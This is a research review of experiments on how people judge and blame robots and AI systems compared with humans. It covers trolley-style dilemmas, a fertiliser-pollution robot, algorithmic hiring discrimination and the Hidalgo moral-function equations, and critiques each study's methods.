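Malle and colleagues attribute the difference in blame for not diverting the train to sympathy. Readers can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to kill a man who was in no danger, so they partly excuse a repairman who leaves the train alone. They do not excuse a robot because they do not imagine it having the same difficulty. In terms of the Path Model of Blame, only the repairman has a good reason for failing to act. This could produce unequal blame even if people thought both agents should have diverted the train.

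The explanation predicts a gap in blame when the agents refrain and little or no gap when they act. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test it, but they published the average blame for each decision in the trolley dilemma.

| Experiment and decision | Human | AI | Extra blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, diverted | 31.4 | 46.3 | 15 |
| First, refrained | 31.9 | 41.6 | 10 |
| Third, diverted | 47.7 | 44.4 | −3 |
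| Third, refrained | 34.0 | 44.4 | 10 |

In both experiments, the AI that refrained from diverting the trolley received about 10 points more blame than the human who refrained, an effect of roughly d = 0.37. The margin of error for the two experiments combined is about 7 points either way. This gap agrees with the thirteen studies from 2025. The gap for diverting the trolley differed between the experiments, and in the first it was larger than the gap for refraining. Reluctance to kill cannot explain why participants were also lenient towards a human who did kill. The interaction between agent and decision was not significant in either experiment, so the results don't establish that refraining is a special case.

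People's own explanations give the idea some support. In 2025, Chen and Xie used the mine-train story again and asked participants to explain their answers. About 14% of those who read about the repairman mainly cited the difference between killing someone and letting people die, compared with 7% of those who read about the robot. The distinction seems to matter more to people when a human has to pull the lever. However, participants were explaining what the agent should do, not how much blame it deserved.

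The results from the drone story fit less well. Refraining also spares an innocent life there, yet participants blamed the pilot more for it. A pilot works within a chain of command, so launching may look like carrying out a mission and canceling like abandoning it. If participants saw it that way, they were excusing the human for following orders, not for being reluctant to kill.

The footbridge dilemma also poses a problem for this explanation. Most people would find it harder to push a stranger to his death than to pull a lever, so they should sympathise even more with a human who refuses to push. But in both of Zhang and colleagues' footbridge experiments, participants blamed the human who refrained about 2 points more than the AI. The explanation could still hold if people consider refusing to push the right choice, since there would then be little to excuse.

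The advice experiment also fits the explanation poorly. Participants blamed human advisers almost equally for recommending action and inaction, but blamed robot advisers more for recommending inaction. They seem to have been demanding more of robots more than sympathizing with humans, though the two are hard to tell apart without a neutral baseline.

More of the evidence fits a broader version of the explanation, in which people use what they know about a human's situation to excuse or justify the decision, and do this less for machines. The relevant part of the situation is the reluctance to kill in the mine story and the chain of command in the drone story. This would explain why blame for the human depends on the decision in both stories, while blame for the machine changes much less. But the broader version is also harder to disprove, because one can usually find a fitting excuse afterward.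 A better test would ask readers how difficult they think the decision was for each agent before asking them about blame.

### When the story mentions the engineers

A robot's behaviour depends on the people who built it, but the original mine-train story does not mention them. Chen and Xie tested whether that omission matters. Between 21 and 23 August 2025, they recruited 1,002 US adults, with quotas that approximated the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant read one of four versions. One had a repairman at the switch, and another had a robot with no mention of its engineers. The other two said that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and participants judged the robot in one and the engineers in the other.

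The story left the decision open. Participants answered yes or no on whether it was permissible for the agent to divert the train and whether the agent should divert it. For the engineers, the questions were whether they were allowed to program the robot to divert the train and whether they should. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
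|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| Robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

Permissibility judgments were equal for the repairman and the robot without visible programmers. The robot was 5.6 points higher on what the agent should do, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). With about 250 people per version, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points higher for the repairman to 13 points higher for the robot. The result rules out a very large difference in norms, but people may still expect somewhat more of the robot.

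Mentioning the programmers reduced support for diverting the train. Compared with the robot described alone, the programmed robot scored 9.2 points lower on permissibility (p = 0.029) and 10.4 points lower on whether it should divert the train (p = 0.008). The engineers scored 8.1 points lower on permissibility (p = 0.053) and 13.4 points lower on whether they should divert it (p = 0.001). When the programmed robot and the engineers were compared with the repairman instead, the gaps in permissibility were almost the same, but the gaps on whether the agent should divert the train were smaller and not significant.

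Several of these results are close to the usual 5% significance threshold, and a different sample could easily have moved them across it. Combining the versions gives a steadier estimate. If the four groups were about equal in size, mentioning programming lowered support by about 9 percentage points on each question, give or take about 6. The effect is probably real, but even in the least favourable version, nearly two-thirds of participants wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice.

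Chen and Xie interpret the fall as a shift from utilitarian judgment, which favours the outcome with the greatest total benefit, towards deontological judgment, which gives weight to duties and prohibitions whatever the result. Participants' written explanations are consistent with this interpretation. The share that relied mainly on rules or duties rose from 17% for the robot described alone to 27% for the engineers. A language model sorted the explanations, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. Participants' knowledge and use of AI made no detectable difference to their answers.

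Of the 333 participants who said that diverting the train was impermissible, 89 also said that the agent should do it. They may have felt that saving four lives was the best choice but that killing the fifth person was still wrong. A survey that asked only about permissibility would have counted them as opponents of the sacrifice, even though they thought the agent should make it.

### Three targets for a machine's behaviour

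Chen and Xie use their results to distinguish three standards that developers might adopt for an AI system: how a human should act in the situation, how a machine should act in it, and how a designer should program a machine to act. Earlier studies had compared only the first two. Developers can't assume that the standards are interchangeable, because support in this experiment was 13 points higher when the question was what the robot should do than when it was what engineers should program it to do.

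However, the experiment doesn't show that people have a special standard for designers. When the story mentioned programming, participants gave similar answers about the robot and the engineers, differing by about 1 point on permissibility and 3 on what they should do. The change came from mentioning the programming, not from asking about a different party. When participants were asked what the robot should do, support for the sacrifice was 79% without any mention of programming and 68% with it.

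Chen and Xie offer two explanations for why programming matters. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, since a program will decide the same way every time, whereas a repairman decides once. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. The comments give some support to both. The view that robots should not make life-and-death decisions appeared in 8% of comments about the robot described alone, 12% of those about the programmed robot, and 6% of those about the engineers. Objections to delegation might explain part of the result for the programmed robot, but they do not explain well why support for the engineers' choice was even lower.

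Chen and Xie did not specify in their story how the engineers had programmed the robot. The engineers might have written an explicit instruction to sacrifice one person for four, or trained the robot on data without anyone choosing that result. People could judge an explicit instruction more harshly because it looks more deliberate, but most current AI systems learn from data. Chen and Xie also didn't ask participants about blame, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would blame the robot more than the repairman for leaving the train alone. Their finding of similar norms is therefore compatible with the difference in blame that Malle and colleagues reported.

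### Fairness against total benefit

The mine train dilemma may also be a poor test for different norms, because most people agree about what to do. Kneer and Viehoff made this point in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), which calls a difference between the norms for humans and machines a "value fork". They consider a fork unlikely in standard sacrificial dilemmas, where most participants favour saving the larger number whether a human or a machine decides. Chen and Xie's figures fit this view, since 73% of participants wanted even the repairman to divert the train.

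Kneer and Viehoff did find that people applied different standards to AIs and humans in stories about allocating scarce resources, where fairness can conflict with total benefit. For example, a hospital with too few doses of a drug could give them to the patients who would gain the most, or give every patient an equal chance. Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff's participants were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over total benefit than to say that a human should.

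By contrast, participants in the 2015 mine-train study wanted the robot to be readier than the human to maximise the number of lives saved, whereas people reading the allocation stories were less willing to let an AI maximise welfare. A developer therefore could not assume from the mine results that people expect a hospital's AI to be utilitarian. The two situations differ in subject, but also in that the mine requires killing someone while an allocation usually means leaving someone without help, so we can't yet tell which difference reverses the answer.

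### Matching the question to the decision

When choosing a measure, researchers should ask the question the decision depends on, ask it about the party the decision concerns, and give participants the facts the eventual judges will have.

A mining company deciding whether to install a robot that diverts trains needs to know, before any accident happens, what people think the robot should do. It should ask them whether engineers should program the robot to divert trains, because that is the choice the company is making and the public will know that someone programmed the robot. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 65% supported programming it this way. Support for diverting the train was 79% when the question was about the robot and did not mention its programmers. The company should also ask separately whether the choice is permissible, since some people want an action that they still consider forbidden.

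If the same company wants to know how people will react after an accident, these figures are of little use. It should ask how much people would blame the robot for each of the two possible decisions. People may blame a robot more than a repairman for leaving the train alone, even if they think both should have acted the same way. The company should also ask how much people would blame it and its engineers, because none of these experiments shows how much of the robot's blame would pass to them.

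An investigator who needs to classify what a machine did, rather than decide who should answer for it, should ask how wrong the act was. Asking how moral it was is not a safe substitute, because the ratings that students in Zhang and colleagues' study gave the human and the AI differed more clearly on that question than on wrongness. When a decision requires several of these judgments, a separate group should make each one, as in Cushman's experiments, so that people don't adjust one answer to match another.

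## Checking whether people credit the machine with knowledge and intent

Participants mostly accept that a robot knows about a danger if the vignette states it. But when they have to work out for themselves why a machine did something wrong, they see intent much less often than they would in a person.

### Knowledge in the fertiliser story

Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 US participants on Mechanical Turk for their story about Jarvis and the polluting fertiliser. They kept 513 after removing people who failed an attention check or rushed. The story had twelve versions, combining three agents (an employee, a company and a robot), two states of knowledge and two outcomes. About 43 people read each version.

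Participants rated wrongness and blame on seven-point scales. They also rated how far they agreed that "Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater" and that "Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater". The table shows the percentage of the variability in each rating that each fact in the story explained, after setting aside the effects of the other facts. The last column shows how much the effect of the illness differed between the employee, the company and the robot.

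| Rating | Whether Jarvis knew | Kind of agent | Whether people fell ill | Difference between agents in the effect of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 18.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Blame | 21.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Jarvis knew | 57.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Jarvis wanted it | 13.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Jarvis's knowledge raised wrongness ratings by similar amounts for all three agents. Participants also attributed knowledge and desire to the three agents about equally. Among participants who read about the robot, knowledge ratings correlated with blame at 0.57, close to the 0.63 for all participants.

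In an earlier version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would blame the employee most, the company less and the robot least. Instead, participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less, but the kind of agent explained under 4% of the variability in blame.

The result for desire is weaker evidence than it looks. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, average agreement that Jarvis wanted it was below the midpoint of the scale for every agent. A farm manager has no obvious reason to want polluted water, so participants attributed little desire to any agent, and the robot's ratings could not fall much lower than the others. Other research does suggest a difference between humans and robots. According to Stuart and Kneer's summary, de Graaf and Malle (2019) found that people explained both human and robot behaviour in terms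 of beliefs and desires, but mentioned a robot's needs and wants less often.

### When "knew" may be a figure of speech

People often say that a car "wants" to change lanes when its indicator flashes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. We treat something as if it had beliefs and desires because that is easier than working out how its design produces its behaviour. Participants who agree that a robot "knew" about the pollution may likewise be treating it as if it had knowledge, without believing that it does.

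Stuart and Kneer considered two ways the intentional stance might lead people to blame a robot. People might adopt the stance without thinking, and take back their claims about the robot's mind once someone pointed them out. Or they might come to believe that the robot really knows things, and still say so when asked.

To decide between these possibilities, the researchers showed participants the story again, with four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. People who had spoken figuratively should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" when Jarvis was a robot, but they did not. The phrasing had a small effect overall, and the effect was not detectably different for the robot (p = 0.39). Stuart and Kneer concluded that participants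 meant their answers literally.

This test isn't decisive, because participants had already rated on the previous screen whether Jarvis knew, and some may have repeated their answer to be consistent. The four statements are also compatible, since anyone who knows something also has information about it. Among participants who read about the robot, ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks correlated at 0.97, which could mean that many people ignored the punctuation. A better test would make participants say either that the robot really knew or that it only stored the information.

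### What the robot can understand

A companion experiment with 347 participants, reported in Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), provides better evidence that people use the word selectively. The researchers varied how much the robot understood. In every version, Jarvis was a robot that knew there was a 20% chance the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater and used it anyway. The researchers were studying recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk of causing harm.

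The simplest robot had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but no concept of pollution or human health. A more capable version had those concepts, could hold a conversation, and could form and test hypotheses about what people were thinking, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The most advanced version also had something resembling emotions; for instance, it had learned to associate "distress" with a low battery.

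Participants rated how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew it was putting local people's health at risk. The robot's sophistication explained 35% of the variability in these ratings and 13% of the variability in blame. The simplest robot scored lower on both measures than the other two. Those two did not differ reliably, so adding emotions made no clear difference.

Participants didn't accept every claim about the robot's mind. They had read that the simplest robot was aware of the risk of pollution, but many doubted that a machine with no concept of health could know it was endangering people's health. Their doubt is hard to explain if they used "knew" only as a loose description of what the robot did. But they may have been judging what information the robot had, without thinking it had a mind.

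Kneer and Stuart concluded that people start to blame a robot for recklessness once it has theory of mind. Their experiment can't show this, because it gave the more capable robot theory of mind, language and the two missing concepts at once. The concepts alone might have been enough for people to blame it.

The robot's sophistication had almost no effect on how wrong participants considered its action, but they blamed the simplest robot less than the others. A researcher who asked only about wrongness would have missed the effect of the robot's ability to understand on blame.

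### Less blame after harm

A bad outcome usually increases the blame people receive. Stuart and Kneer found this for the employee and the company when Jarvis did not know about the side effect. But participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. The researchers had not expected this result, which they called the inverse outcome effect.

The evidence for the reversal is weak. The drop in blame for the robot was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). About 45 people read each robot version, and both drops were about d = 0.4, with a margin of error about as large. There is stronger evidence that the outcome affected blame differently for the different agents (p < 0.001), but that difference explained only 4% of the variability in blame.

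Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people who read about a harmful outcome look for a human to answer for it. Blaming the robot could let that human off, so they play down what the robot knew and how much blame it deserves. They have no need to do this when nobody is hurt. Participants' knowledge ratings give this explanation some support. When Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the employee (p = 0.027), but not when nobody fell ill.

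The earlier version of the paper offers two other explanations. People may use blame to teach, so they would correct a robot that had taken a risk without harming anyone, but blame the humans behind it once someone was hurt. Or they may blame to make an example of someone, which can work on people but not on robots, because unplugging one robot does not warn the others. Stuart and Kneer point out that this last explanation doesn't account for the high blame the robot received when nobody was harmed.

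If people are searching for a responsible human or organisation, the reversal should weaken when they can blame one. In Kneer and Stuart's companion experiment, participants also rated the farming company, and the outcome had no significant effect on blame for the robot (p = 0.42). This result fits that explanation, but participants rated the robot before the company, and the story involved a 20% risk rather than a side effect that was certain. The original reversal may also have been a chance finding.

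By contrast, Hong's *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (2020), which Stuart and Kneer discuss, found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and that this gap widened as the harm increased. The reversal is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Stuart and Kneer warn that, if it is real, AI systems that learn from people's criticism could become more likely to take riskier actions, because people would criticise them less when they did more harm.

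### When people have to infer intent

Participants in the fertiliser experiments were told what Jarvis knew. People who see a machine misbehave usually lack this information and must infer its state of mind from what it did. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, used one-sentence stories that described only what an observer would see, such as a dog-training robot jabbing a dog to make it do tricks or a robotic mascot booing its own school's team.

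In their second study, 281 participants each judged six such acts, committed either by machines or by humans. For each act, they chose one of four descriptions: intentional with good reasons, intentional without a good reason, unintentional by someone who had a responsibility to act differently, or unintentional by someone without that responsibility.

| Judgment | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
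| Described the act as intentional | 81.7% | 44.2% |
| Ability to change the outcome (1 to 4) | 3.60 | 2.01 |
| Wrongness (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Blame (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 2.34 |

Participants in Maninger and Shank's study considered the acts almost equally wrong whether a human or a machine committed them, but they blamed the machines far less. The published figures imply that this gap in blame shrank from about 1.5 points to roughly a quarter of a point after adjusting for perceived ability, intention, reasons, responsibility and wrongness. People seem to have blamed machines less mainly because they saw less intent and less control in them. Perceived ability predicted blame more strongly than perceived intent did, so doubts about intent are only part of the explanation.

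This analysis can't establish what caused what, because the same participants rated both blame and the reasons for it. Someone who had already decided not to blame a robot might have rated its ability lower to match. Also, in one of the eighteen pairs of stories, the human referee "intentionally" made bad calls that helped a favoured team, while the robot version left out "intentionally". That one pair can't account for a difference of 37 percentage points in perceived intent.

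Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found a similar pattern with real incidents. They took wrongs by AI systems that people had reported experiencing and wrote nearly identical versions about humans. Participants judged the humans more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. A second study produced the same results, and showing participants the contrasting version made no significant difference. In their own words, participants often described the AI as programmed and therefore not intending the result. They described humans as either fully responsible or having made a mistake.

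Shank and DeSanti (2018) had earlier found similar hesitation. As Stuart and Kneer summarise it, participants read about seven real incidents, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked almost only women with lighter skin. Participants were comfortable calling the judge's action wrong, but fewer than half would say it was a moral violation. Telling participants about the system's algorithm increased both the mind they perceived in it and the blame they assigned.

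### Discrimination without a prejudiced motive

Doubts about a machine's motives matter most when the motive is a large part of what makes an act wrong. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments on reactions to hiring decisions that disadvantaged women. The researchers based their first story on an algorithm that Amazon developed to screen job applications, which penalised phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Participants read that either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated the applications from one to five stars.

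People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. Bigman and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants seeing less prejudiced motivation in the algorithm. Employers can have many reasons for preferring one candidate, so observers look for clues that the decision-maker is prejudiced. They may judge humans this way too, for instance by suspecting less prejudice when a woman turns down another woman. If so, people could be applying the same standard to algorithms and humans, and feeling less outrage at the algorithm because they see less prejudice in it.

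The researchers also had reason to expect more outrage at the algorithm, because a single program can reject thousands of people and unusual wrongs often seem worse than familiar ones. Participants were still less outraged at the algorithm because they saw less motive behind its actions. The same pattern appeared among more than 150 employees of Norwegian technology firms, including those who said they knew more about AI. In another of the experiments, participants were more outraged when the algorithm came from male programmers at a company known for sexist practices, which suggests that people can attribute the missing motive to a machine's makers.

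Less outrage at a decision does not always mean that people hold the organisation less responsible. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company responsible for discrimination when an algorithm, rather than a human, had discriminated. But *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered Dutch experiment with 2,483 participants, found that people held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by algorithms than by humans. The two sets of studies differ in country and type of organisation, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

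### Raising perceived mind

If people blame machines less because they see less mind in them, they should blame a machine more when it seems more capable of thought. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested this by changing little more than a label. Their participants read about workplace and other accidents involving either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one, a metal rod that the machine was moving impaled the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. The stories did not describe what the machine knew or chose.

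Participants rated the robot's agency using statements such as "is able to exert self-control". The label raised both perceived agency and blame in two studies, with 145 and 143 participants. Perceived experience stayed near zero for both labels, so people did not need to think a robot had feelings to blame it more. In a third study, 282 participants blamed a military robot more for a girl's death when it had better sensors, better navigation and less human oversight.

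Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used a more human description. In one experiment, 163 participants read about an AI that had distributed COVID-19 vaccines unfairly or censored important news. Some read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old who liked coffee and had a dog. The study measured perceived mind by asking how far participants thought the AI was aware of its surroundings, could plan, could make intentional decisions, could feel emotions and had a personality. All figures in the table are on seven-point scales.

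| Experiment | What changed | Rise in perceived agency or mind | Rise in blame or fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawtry and Callan, first study | "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Dawtry and Callan, second study | "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Dawtry and Callan, third study | More sophisticated military robot | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Joo, second study | Name, age, appearance and hobbies | 0.72 | 0.67 |

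Blame rose modestly in all four experiments but remained low. Even when Joo's AI was described as having a name and a dog, participants rated its fault at an average of 3.0 out of 7. In a further experiment, 101 participants divided responsibility by percentage after an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. They assigned the AI 10.2% when it was described as "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar, and 5.8% when it had no such description. The company's share fell as the AI's rose. Joo reports the difference in the AI's share as significant using a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The more common two-tailed test would give p ≈ 0.09.

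These experiments show that descriptions can change blame, but they show less clearly that perceived mind is the reason. Giving an AI a name and hobbies changes more than how mentally capable it seems, and "autonomous robot" differs from "machine" in two words at once. In their first two studies, Dawtry and Callan also combined blame with agreement that the robot had caused the accident, so part of the increase could be in causal responsibility. In the third, they measured only moral responsibility and blameworthiness and still found an increase (d = 0.33). Zhang and colleagues have tested a separate question, whether perceived agency also changes how much weight people give to harm.

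Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, and Dawtry and Callan published in 2023, so the averages may be out of date even if the effect still runs in the same direction.

### Which acts bring out the reluctance

Maninger and Shank's second study compares the widest range of acts. It used six categories from moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments in different cultures draw on a small set of basic concerns. For each act, participants chose which kind of violation it was or said it was not wrong. The last two columns show how many chose the expected category.

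| Kind of act | Example | Was the machine's act judged less wrong? | Expected category, human | Expected category, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Jabbing a dog | Yes | 69% | 65% |
| Unfairness | Bribing a contractor | No clear difference | 77% | 71% |
| Betrayal | Booing one's own school team | No clear difference | 49% | 44% |
| Subversion | Turning away while being questioned | Yes | 56% | 21% |
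| Degradation | Leaving a battery on a dead body | Uncertain (p = 0.08) | 50% | 43% |
| Oppression | Banning bright colours at work | No clear difference | 53% | 34% |

Participants were most clearly reluctant to accuse machines of subversion. When a machine defied its user, 39% saw nothing wrong, compared with 18% when an employee did the same to a boss. An employee who walks away during questioning rejects the boss's authority, but people may not see a robot as part of a hierarchy it could rebel against. Participants were also less likely to see a machine than a human as oppressing someone, although they considered the behaviour about as wrong.

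The findings on unfairness appear to conflict. Maninger and Shank found no clear difference in how wrong people judged unfair acts by humans and by machines. In the experiments in *How Humans Judge Machines*, people judged humans more harshly in scenarios involving unfairness, mostly because they attributed different intentions to humans and machines. The wording of the stories could explain the conflict. Readers can hardly avoid assuming a purpose when an assistant is "bribing" someone or a referee is helping a "favored team", but they can read that a hiring algorithm gives women low scores without assuming one.

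Two studies that Stuart and Kneer summarise fit this explanation. In *Racism, responsibility and autonomy in HCI* (2019), Hong and Williams found that people blamed an AI and a human equally for parole decisions based on racist assumptions. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer found that people attributed deceptive intentions to robots about as readily as to humans, and blamed both similarly for lying. Participants in the parole study learned the basis for the decision, and a lie is hard to describe without implying an intention to deceive.

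People therefore seem most reluctant when an act is wrong largely because of its motive or the agent's social position, and the story leaves them to infer that motive or position. They are less reluctant when the story states what the machine knew or describes the act in words that imply a purpose. Harm fits this pattern less well, since participants mostly agreed that the machines' harmful acts were harmful but still judged them somewhat less wrong than humans'. An experiment could test this explanation by keeping a hiring decision the same while varying whether a human or a machine makes it and whether participants learn the motive.

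Researchers should ask separately whether people think a machine knew about a danger, wanted the harm and acted intentionally, because people may think it knew without thinking it wanted the harm or intended its action. If the public will see only a machine's behaviour, researchers should leave its knowledge and motives out of the story and ask participants what they infer about them.

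## Estimating how much outcomes and intentions count

After deciding how harmful an act was and how far the agent meant it, people combine the two into a judgment. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a 2021 book by César Hidalgo and four colleagues, makes the best-known claim in this field about how they do so: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." The book reports more than 80 experiments with 5,904 people in the United States.

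If the claim is right, people could believe that neither a driver nor a self-driving car intended an accident and still judge the car more harshly. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo wrote that people treat intent as irrelevant when they judge machines. But in the book, he and his colleagues call the contrast a simplification, because perceived intent affected judgments of machines too.

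### When the machine comes off worse, and when it doesn't

In one of the book's scenarios, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. A different group of about 150 to 200 people read each version.

When the decision-maker took a risk to save everyone and failed, participants judged the algorithm's decision as more wrong than the politician's. They thought the two decisions were equally intentional but rated the algorithm's as more harmful, even though the damage to the town was the same. When the attempt succeeded, participants again rated the politician's decision as morally better. This fits poorly with the idea that people judge machines only by results, since they should then rate an algorithm very highly for saving a whole town. When the decision-maker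 chose the safe option, participants judged the politician and the algorithm alike. Stories about a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

Other scenarios went in different directions, as the table shows.

| Scenario | Which act seemed more intentional? | Which act did people judge worse? |
|---|---|---|
| A car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian | The machine's, slightly | The machine's |
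| A demolition crew fails to notice a flag on a school and buries it in rubble | No difference | No difference |
| A cleaner uses an old national flag to wash a bathroom floor | The human's | The human's |
| A university recruiter is biased against African American applicants | The human's | The human's |

These results rule out a general prejudice against machines, though the gap for discrimination was small. Hidalgo told City Journal that people judged biased humans only slightly more harshly than biased machines.

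Participants also tended to see human acts as either clearly deliberate or clearly accidental, while they rated the intent of machines closer to the middle. They therefore excused a human driver's crash more completely than a self-driving car's. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see the human's accident as bad luck and the machine's as an error. If so, people judge the machine more harshly partly because they think something different happened, and only partly because they apply a different standard to machines.

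### The moral function

To estimate the rule itself, Hidalgo and colleagues used a moral function, an equation that predicts how wrong people think an act is from how harmful and how intentional they think it is:

W = B₀ + B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

W is judged wrongness, H is perceived harm and I is perceived intent, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant B₀ is the predicted wrongness of an act that seems neither harmful nor intentional. B₁ is the weight of harm when people see no intent, and B₂ is the weight of intent when they see no harm.

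The last term multiplies harm by intent, so the weight of each depends on the other. The weight of harm is B₁ + B₃I, which grows as the act looks more deliberate, and the weight of intent is B₂ + B₃H, which grows as the act looks more harmful. If B₃ is large and B₁ is small, people condemn harm mostly when they think the agent meant it.

Hidalgo and colleagues fitted the function to more than 27,000 responses. Harm without intent counted almost twice as much against a machine (B₁ = 0.345) as against a human (B₁ = 0.182). The combination of harm and intent counted more against a human (B₃ = 0.513) than against a machine (B₃ = 0.303), enough that extra harm counted slightly more against humans when an act looked almost completely deliberate.

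The slogan is a loose summary of this result. Perceived intent alone explained no more than 2% of the variability in wrongness, for humans as well as machines, while harm alone explained over 40% for both. Intent's share was low partly because the book's wrongness scale ran from "extremely right" to "extremely wrong". Intent makes good deeds look better and bad deeds look worse, and the two effects largely cancel when the same analysis includes both kinds. Still, people pay close attention to outcomes when they judge humans, and the difference between humans and machines is in how much an apparent lack of intent softens the judgment.

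### Nine stories about Alice

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo fitted the function again with a scale that measured only how wrong people thought each act was. They recruited 719 people in the UK and kept 625 after removing those who failed an attention check or gave the same answer throughout. Each participant read a description of Alice, rated her mental capacities, and then judged her actions in nine scenarios, including the failed tsunami rescue, the swerving car and the flag in the bathroom. Eight of the nine came from the book. The results mostly went in the same direction as before, but the effects were smaller.

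Alice was a human for 118 participants and a machine for the other 507. The machine had one of four descriptions, each combining high or low agency with high or low experience. The descriptions differed by a few words, and participants' ratings of Alice's capacities changed accordingly.

For the human Alice, the fitted function was

W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

Zhang and colleagues simplified the results for machines to one equation for low agency and one for high agency:

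Low agency: W = 0.198 + 0.38H + 0.222I

High agency: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

Intent has a positive weight even in the low-agency equation, which contradicts the claim that it is irrelevant for machines.

To see what the equations imply, take a severe accident, with perceived harm of 0.9 and perceived intent of 0.1. For a human,

W = 0.161 + (0.204 × 0.9) + (0.372 × 0.1) + (0.226 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.40

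A severe deliberate wrong has the same harm but an intent of 0.9. The table gives the predicted wrongness in both cases.

| Agent | Severe accident | Severe deliberate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| High-agency machine | 0.44 | 0.84 |

For the accident, the low-agency machine scores 0.16 higher than the human, about a sixth of the whole scale. For the deliberate wrong, it scores 0.12 lower. The order reverses somewhere in between, at the level of intent where the two equations give the same answer. With harm fixed at 0.9, that is where

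0.345 + 0.575I = 0.540 + 0.222I

which gives I ≈ 0.55. Below that level people judge the machine more harshly, and above it they judge the human more harshly. The median rating of intent in the experiment was only 0.2, so most of the data lie on the side where the machine does worse. At that intent and the median harm of 0.4, the predicted gap is only about 0.06. The large differences occur in severe cases.

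These comparisons assume that people see equal intent in the human and the machine, but people often see less in the machine. Suppose participants rate the harm of a biased admissions decision at 0.7 for both agents, but rate intent at 0.8 for a human recruiter and 0.4 for a low-agency algorithm. The predicted wrongness is 0.73 for the recruiter and 0.55 for the algorithm, a gap of 0.18. Under the human rule, the algorithm would have scored 0.52. Lower perceived intent therefore reduces the algorithm's score by 0.21, while the use of a separate rule for machines raises it by about 0.04. In a case like this, people would be more lenient to the algorithm entirely because they saw less intent in it.

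### Does apparent agency make people judge machines like humans?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people judge a machine more like a human when it seems to have more agency, but not when it seems to have more experience. Averaged over every combination of harm and intent, the gap between judgments of the machine and the human in their simplified equations is about 0.07 for the low-agency machine and about 0.03 for the high-agency machine.

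That conclusion depends partly on how the researchers simplified their equation for machines. The full equation had separate terms for how agency and experience change the weights of harm, intent and their combination. They estimated it twice, with and without participant fixed effects. Fixed effects adjust for each person's general harshness, so that someone who rates everything as very wrong doesn't distort the result. They then kept only the terms that were statistically significant both times and set the rest to zero.

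One of the terms they dropped reduces the weight of intent as agency rises. Its estimate was −0.120 without the adjustment (not significant) and −0.317 with it (significant). Restoring the dropped terms changes the results. The next table compares the weights for a human and for machines described as having little experience. It gives the weight of harm at the median level of intent, and the weight of intent at the median level of harm.

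| Equation | Harm: human | Harm: low-agency machine | Harm: high-agency machine | Intent: human | Intent: low-agency machine | Intent: high-agency machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| All terms | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All terms, with fixed effects | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

In every row, people gave harm less weight when the machine seemed to have more agency, meaning that it seemed better able to plan and control itself. This brought their judgments of machines' accidents closer to their judgments of humans' accidents. Agency's effect on the weight people gave to intent appears only in the simplified equations. It disappears when all the terms are included and reverses with fixed effects.

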